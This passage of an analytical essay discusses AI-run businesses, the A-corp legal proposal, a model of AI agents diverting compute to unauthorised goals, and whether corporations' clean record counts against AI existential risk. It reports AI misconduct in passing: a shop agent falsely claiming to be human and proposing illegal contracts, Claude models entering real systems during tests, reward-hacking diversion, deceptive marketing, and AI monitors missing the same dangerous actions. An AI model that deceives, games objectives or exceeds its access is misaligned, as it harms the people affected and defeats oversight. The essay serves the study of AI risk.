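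The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a founder could remain a member without ever interfering, and that needs no loophole. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder has AI agents research the market, build the prototype and pitch to investors without oversight. If the pitch agent invents its sales forecasts, that would be fraud if a person did it, but the agent is not a legal person and the founder may not have known. Kolt adds that such agents would also use the law themselves, by making contracts and perhaps going to court.

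### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues want to give courts something they can punish. In their example, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

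One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. A contract or sale made without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's act.

This would connect every such act to an owner, whom a court could hold responsible for harm the owner could reasonably have prevented. The A-corp would also own the money, energy and computing power that an agent needs for almost any goal. Because a court could take these away, even an agent that cares nothing for the law would have a reason to obey it. Arbel and colleagues also expect that A-corps that give control to agents with conflicting goals would waste their resources and fail, so the survivors would each have coherent goals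 and respond sensibly to penalties.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that they treat AI too much like a person. The objection is not a serious problem for the proposal, because fines already influence companies even though companies have no feelings.

An AI that behaves well only until it can escape punishment is a harder problem. Suppose an A-corp owns $1 million, and courts catch half of all frauds and take everything the offender has, including the proceeds. A fraud is then profitable on average if it brings in more than $1 million. An A-corp is therefore hard to deter if it has few assets or can move its money into something like the Tornado Cash pools. Regulators could require a deposit or insurance that grows with the harm an A-corp could do.

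Gradual disempowerment is the most difficult objection to A-corps. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI may own, whereas A-corps would deliberately put assets under AI management. People would still be the legal owners, but owners who cannot follow what their A-corp is doing would be much like the East India Company's directors in London. Selection could make this worse by favouring A-corps that guard their resources and pursue coherent goals, whether or not people share those goals.

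### Trials of AI-run businesses

The AI-run businesses of 2025 and 2026 were not yet in danger of escaping their owners' control. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and Claude once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Newer models and better tools improved the results, and by the end of 2025 the shop had branches in New York and London and rarely lost money in a given week.

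Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the boss approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". The boss ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it shared many of its weaknesses. Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering customers worked better than adding a boss.

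People still had to stop some bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, which American law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with $100,000 and made Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, its manager. By September, $60,000 was left, according to the press reports in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, the rest would last seven or eight months. A visiting reporter had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was standing there. The clerk told another reporter that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

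Luna still relied on people to dismiss a worker. It recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed it and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, found suppliers and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, probably because earlier orders were no longer in its memory. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000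 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was for setup. But sales were still low in November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimates that AI could replace people in a vending machine business now, at a company like Walmart in two years, and in health care in five. The office shop gives some support to the vending machine estimate, but the store and the café give little to the Walmart one. They are not strong evidence against it either, since many small shops lose money in their first year. All of these businesses still relied on people legally.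 For example, Andon Labs employs the San Francisco store's staff and guarantees their pay, and its founders signed the lease.

### Whether prices would discipline AI agents

A more competent AI manager might still use a company's computing power for something its owners never wanted. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, mathematically models whether market prices would discourage this.

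In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing power. The agent divides it between useful work and a task nobody authorised, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score.

Prices push AI agents that care about profit towards useful work. If agents across the economy divert more computing power from that work, the supply of useful AI shrinks, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI is then scarcer and the labour it works with is cheaper, so an additional unit of useful AI earns more.

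But diversion also raises the chance of an accident that hits every firm, for example through computer systems they all use. Such an accident would wipe out profits but leave the agents' scores untouched. As it becomes more likely, profit becomes less attractive relative to the score, so agents divert more.

In Pinter's illustration, the accident destroys 99 per cent of output, and the two forces balance at three levels of diversion. His equations give the other figures:

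| Share of computing power diverted | Chance of the accident | Average output left for people, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | Under 2% |

Only the lowest and highest levels are stable. If agents expect 30 per cent diversion, they choose less than that, and as expectations adjust, diversion falls to 3 per cent. If they expect 40 per cent, they choose more, and diversion climbs to 87 per cent. The same agents with the same objectives can therefore produce a prosperous economy or a ruined one, depending on what they expect of each other, much as in a bank run.

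A small change in what agents value can also tip the economy from one outcome to the other. In the illustration, the score has a weight of 0.023. If the weight rises above about 0.027, the good outcome disappears. Returning the weight to 0.023 would not restore the good outcome if agents still expected the bad one, because the bad outcome disappears only below about 0.017.

The market's discipline on AI agents would also weaken as AI took over more of production, because a shortage of useful AI would then raise its value by less. If a is the amount of useful AI, the value of one more unit is proportional to a^(γ − 1), where γ measures how strongly output depends on AI. With γ at 0.2, as in the illustration, halving the useful AI makes the next unit about 74 per cent more valuable. With γ at 0.9, in an economy where AI does nearly everything, the same halving makes it only about 7 per cent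 more valuable.

Pinter chose these numbers to show what is possible. When he asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is only weakly reassuring, because the estimates were guesses about systems like the models themselves, and the models' adverse scenarios allowed for much larger losses.

The model also gives governments a reason to limit investment in AI. Each investor ignores the risk that its AI adds for everyone else, so in the basic version a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off. In a version with two industries, though, the market can invest too little in one of them.

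### Which restraints would remain

An AI-run company would have no employees who could refuse an order or leak documents to a journalist, and no managers who fear prison. Courts would have to rely on penalties against the company and its owners. The company might also act faster than governments could respond.

Developers could replace some of the checks that people now provide by training AI systems to refuse illegal orders and by keeping complete records of what each agent did. The records might make an AI-run company easier to investigate than a human one. But whoever controls the training decides what the systems will refuse. A government might be able to update its drones overnight to fire on a crowd, which a general cannot do with human soldiers.

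Outside restraints on an organisation are more likely to survive when AI replaces its people. An AI-run company still has to buy electricity and computing power, and its suppliers can cut it off. Courts can freeze its bank account. Its licences can still expire, although someone has to enforce the expiry. An exchange could still pause trading automatically, however fast the traders were.

Most of these restraints rely on a state that is stronger than the company. Only other states could restrain a state that no longer needed soldiers, officials or taxpayers, and they would be under pressure to replace their own people too. The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters. If a country's companies run on AI but its courts, police, army and power stations still need people, the country can shut a company down. If AI replaces the army and police first, citizens could lose their protection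 against the state while most of them still have jobs.

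## Does living alongside corporations count against AI risk?

Companies run by people have taxed a starving province, sold cigarettes and cast doubt on climate science, but none has come close to ending human life. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used this fact to test the standard argument that AI might end it. An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

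### An argument that proves too much

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reduced the standard argument to three steps:

1. If people build AI systems that are more capable than any human, any given system will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be so far from what people want that achieving them would be about as bad as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, they will probably take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

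Grace then replaced "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that covers everything people value, and a company that wants only revenue might serve its customers well for years before using its power against them. Companies are also better than individuals at gathering money and influence. It would follow that companies will very probably ruin the future. Grace accepted that companies pose real problems of this kind, but hardly anyone thinks those problems will kill us all.

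If an argument leads to a false conclusion, one of its steps must be false or incomplete. Grace names three differences that might explain why companies have not destroyed the world: they are made of people who can rein them in, they are not smart enough, and they are not coherent enough. If one of these is the explanation, she says, the argument about AI has to include it. Someone then has to show that AI lacks the same restraint.

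One reader thought this was unfair because Grace had written the outline herself and researchers had discussed the differences at length elsewhere. But those discussions had not settled how much each difference matters. The outline also defines superhuman AI as only somewhat more capable than the most capable person, and companies show that such an advantage is not enough to overpower everyone else.

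The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied by changing that part of the argument. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems because some of the things people want are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all disease, or winning an election when the other side also has a powerful AI. Eventually, they argue, some system will be able to overpower humanity, even if the early superhuman ones cannot. They see no clear way for companies to reach that point, since even Walmart employs only about one in 4,000 people worldwide and its staff do not coordinate perfectly. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, answered on Twitter that people can't combine into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, we would need to give those corporations good values too.

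This repairs the argument but makes it depend on a forecast that AI will pass the dangerous level before people learn to control it. Grace allowed for this possibility in her conclusion, calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### People who can refuse

Arbital points out that even a tobacco company consists of people who would balk at a plan that killed them too. The law also punishes individuals. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, its shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* wrote that large corporate conspiracies tend to leak.

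This explains why no company has tried to kill everyone. It explains less well how companies treat outsiders. The East India Company's officials, for example, kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine.

Staff also make companies safer by filling in what their instructions leave out. A warehouse manager told to cut heating bills will usually not let the workers freeze. This is partly why governments can give powerful institutions very loose goals. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it mostly does so within the law. A commenter in a later debate remarked that if an AI could do the Federal Reserve's job and was just as controllable, people would say alignment had been solved.

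Today's AI models also fill in many such gaps, because they learned from human writing. Grace expected something like this and compared human values to faces. Leaving out the nose ruins a face, she said, but AI that has learned from photographs almost never leaves it out. Soares objected that if you ask such a system for the most face-like image possible, the result does not look human. Other readers pointed out that nobody uses image generators that way.

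Both sides have a point. An AI that produces typical faces stays close to its examples, but one that searches for the highest possible score can end up far from any example, where the scoring may be badly wrong. Developers train current models in both ways, first to imitate human writing and then, by trial and error, to score well on tasks. The more a model's behaviour comes from the second kind of training, the less that behaviour resembles an ordinary employee's.

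An AI model also doesn't face prison, so it refuses harmful orders only if its training makes it refuse. Even then, it has to know what it is doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet.

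### Limited ability

Companies are seldom much better at strategy than their best employee, which helps explain why no company has outwitted the rest of the world. Governments have the same limit, but they still built nuclear arsenals.

Limited ability is also the main reason to think that the AI of 2026 is not yet catastrophic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By the following summer, Anthropic called the risk low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and only later argues that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely.

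METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but did not remove anything.

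If AI's limited ability is the main protection, that protection will last only as long as the limits do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. It still misread subtle instructions at times, and METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of its abilities. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks.

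METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. The limits on AI can change between one review and the next, whereas companies have had much the same mental limits for four centuries.

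### Conflicting aims

A company's staff have conflicting goals, and a commenter on Grace's essay argued that these conflicts multiply as the company adds people and levels of management. Arbital notes that executives are sometimes lazy even when their company faces competition, and that directors will not do literally anything to keep a company in business. The East India Company's officials enriched themselves while the company went broke. This kind of incoherence makes a company unlikely to take over the world, but the company can still do harm.

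Grace thinks AI systems may be incoherent as well. In theory, a system that always does what best achieves a fixed goal has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. But no real system can do all the necessary calculations, so every one is what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes towards its goal in some situations and misses opportunities in others. She imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North", without ever looking for a cleverer way to do so. Buyers might prefer such systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unexpected ways.

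Jenner and Treutlein answered that it depends on how hard the task is. A system that reliably does something all of humanity has failed to do must have found a new method, and many new methods involve gathering resources or manipulating people. This is a good reason to worry about an AI whose job is to win elections. It applies less to mathematics or board games. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the experts but only involved putting a stone on a board.

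The same commenter on Grace's essay thought AI would have no trouble coordinating with itself, but experiments with teams of copies suggest otherwise. The largest teams that Wang and colleagues tested did worse than smaller ones, apparently because the agents imitated one another. A company's staff fail to coordinate because they want different things, whereas these agents seem to have agreed too easily. This kind of failure is less reassuring, because a bad plan would meet little opposition inside the team. But the agents were working on tasks that people had set, so the results are not evidence about whether copies would cooperate against people.

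Copies of a model can also have conflicting goals. Two copies that run shops on the same street are rivals if each wants its own shop to make the most money. If each copy wants above all to keep itself running, they will compete whenever computing power is scarce. Identical copies have a strong reason to cooperate only when they want the same thing for the world, such as more paperclips, no matter which copy makes them.

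### Time to respond

Companies are slow enough that governments usually have time to deal with them. Parliament eventually dealt with the East India Company, but only after many people had died in the Bengal famine.

AI works much faster than the people who supervise it. The earliest known break-in during Anthropic's security tests happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. To look for others, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them. The search found no further cases as serious as the four.

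AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the reply that AI can help people take part in decisions faster. Anthropic's search is an example, but both the reviewer and the models under review were Claude. People can keep up this way only if they can trust the AI that reads for them.

### Rivals of equal strength

Arbital also stresses that every company has to deal with other companies of its size, larger alliances, governments, customers and the public. The people in these groups think about as fast and as well as the company's own. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, suggests that some companies would keep nuclear weapons if governments let them. If so, companies owe part of their good record to governments, and government restraint seems to be the best single explanation of why they have not done worse.

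In late 2026, several AI companies have models of roughly similar ability, so this restraint still exists for AI. AI Impacts suggests that people could track which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for users, as companies compete for customers. This works only for qualities that users can see. When El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, deceptive marketing rose by more than sales.

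AI systems could also monitor one another, but they may miss the same dangerous actions. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from different companies. If the monitors' misses were equally correlated, about 7.9 per cent would get past both (0.1² + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the second monitor would add very little.

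A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply used soldiers to illustrate how equally powerful agents limit one another. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca Empire with 168 Spaniards, and a force with modern weapons could probably be far smaller. But no soldier today can seize even a small city alone, because other people also have modern weapons. A soldier who wants power has to persuade others to join a coup, and plotters have good reason not to trust one another. On this view, the danger depends on whether AI systems would collude.

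The Inca example is less comforting than the commenter suggests. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war, and thousands of the Incas' local enemies fought on his side. A weak newcomer can therefore win by joining a conflict between stronger parties, and an AI system could likewise look for allies among people. Someone replying to the commenter added that a sudden jump in one system's ability would upset the balance, and that people could gradually lose control without any collusion, while still legally owning everything.

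### Whether the comparison is a fallacy

Yudkowsky's objections to the corporate analogy seem at first to answer Grace. One is that people who use the analogy reason "precedented, therefore harmless". Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* illustrates this with someone who says that society already controls hydrogen bombs, which produce enormous heat by fusing light elements, and so could control a supernova. Putting hydrogen bombs and supernovas in one category does not mean the same precautions will work on both.

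People do make arguments similar to the one the page addresses, though a reader commented that it quotes nobody making that argument and might be attacking a straw man. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he often hears that because some past worry came to nothing, the worry about AI will too. He answers that other past worries came true.

Grace's argument differs because she does not conclude that AI is harmless. Suppose an astronomer says that a nearby supernova would kill everyone because it fuses elements and releases heat. A critic could point out that hydrogen bombs do the same and people are still here. The critic would mean that the astronomer had left out the amount of energy, not that supernovas are safe. The largest bomb ever tested released about 2 × 10^17 joules, and a supernova releases about 10^44. With those figures, the astronomer's argument works. The argument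 for AI risk needs a similar figure for how much more capable than people a system must be to overpower them all, and nobody has one.

The charge comes closer to fitting the argument that people can manage AI through competition because they manage companies that way. This argument does assume that what works on companies will work on something more capable. It is a fallacy only if nobody gives a reason to expect the method to keep working.

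Yudkowsky's other objection is that calling corporations the real danger derails the discussion. This doesn't apply to Grace either, because she brings up corporations only to test an argument about AI. One of her readers hoped that more people would work on the risks from "large and powerful systems", including big corporations, but that reader wanted people to worry about corporations in addition to AI.

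### What a clean record proves

Companies have never caused human extinction, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a record proves. If each company has a chance p of destroying humanity in any year, the chance of no disaster in N company-years is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest p that the record does not rule out at the usual 95 per cent level:

p ≈ 3/N.

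With 10,000 large companies over 100 years, N is a million, so each company's chance of destroying humanity in a given year is below about three in a million. Together, the 10,000 companies could still have a 3 per cent chance each year. The number of companies cancels out, so the limit on the total risk depends only on how many years have passed.

Britain made it cheap to found companies in 1844, 182 years ago. Our survival since then limits the total extinction risk from companies to 3/182, or about 1.6 per cent a year, which would still allow about an 80 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Hardly anyone thinks companies are that dangerous, because we know how they work and what they can do. The record alone is too short to justify that confidence, and nobody understands advanced AI nearly as well.

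The calculation also treats the years as independent trials under constant conditions. But companies may have been safe because they need human staff, and the record includes no companies that can do without them. The record is also unfinished, since companies are now building the most advanced AI, and if it destroys humanity, companies will have done so too. One of Grace's readers remarked that someone who warned 500 years ago that corporations would end life on Earth would then have been right.

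Extinction is also unusual because nobody would be left to record it. Some writers conclude that our survival is no evidence of safety, since anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whatever the risk was. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests otherwise. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired has good reason to think they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have drawn any conclusion if they had killed him.

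Disasters that leave survivors avoid this difficulty. Even on the highest estimate, the Bengal famine killed only about 1.3 per cent of the world's population at the time, and no company has been involved in a disaster that killed anywhere close to 10 per cent. If companies were able to kill everyone, we would expect some disasters of that size first, so the absence of such disasters is reassuring. The same absence would be less reassuring about an AI that understood its situation and caused no trouble until it was sure to win.

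A record's reliability also depends on how thoroughly people searched for failures. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by checking about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth.

### When AI only partly resembles a company

A short calculation shows how much the fact that companies haven't destroyed humanity should reassure someone about AI. Let D be the claim that a superintelligence with imperfect goals would destroy humanity, and suppose the person initially gives D a 50 per cent chance. Let s be the chance that companies also have whatever would make such a superintelligence deadly. If D is true and companies do have it, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a company would have destroyed humanity by now.

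The chance of a clean record is then 1 − 0.9s if D is true, and 1 if D is false. Bayes' theorem gives

chance of D after seeing the clean record = (1 − 0.9s) ÷ (2 − 0.9s).

| Chance that companies share the deadly feature (s) | Chance of D after the clean record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 0% | 50% |

The 50 and 90 per cent figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The record of companies is strong evidence against AI risk if they certainly share the deadly feature, but it hardly matters if the chance that they share it is only 20 per cent. Someone who thinks staff, slowness or rivals keep companies safe should choose a low s for an AI that would have none of these restraints.

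Developers can affect how closely an AI system resembles a company. If the system needs a person's approval for each important step, and several other organisations can shut it down, the resemblance is fairly close, and companies' record is some evidence that it will be safe. That evidence weakens if the developer later removes the approvals to save time.

Earlier AI models are a closer comparison than companies. Anthropic argues that its experience with previous models makes hidden, severe misalignment unlikely in current ones, but acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If earlier models did no serious harm mainly because they lacked the ability, their record is weak evidence about the first model that has it.
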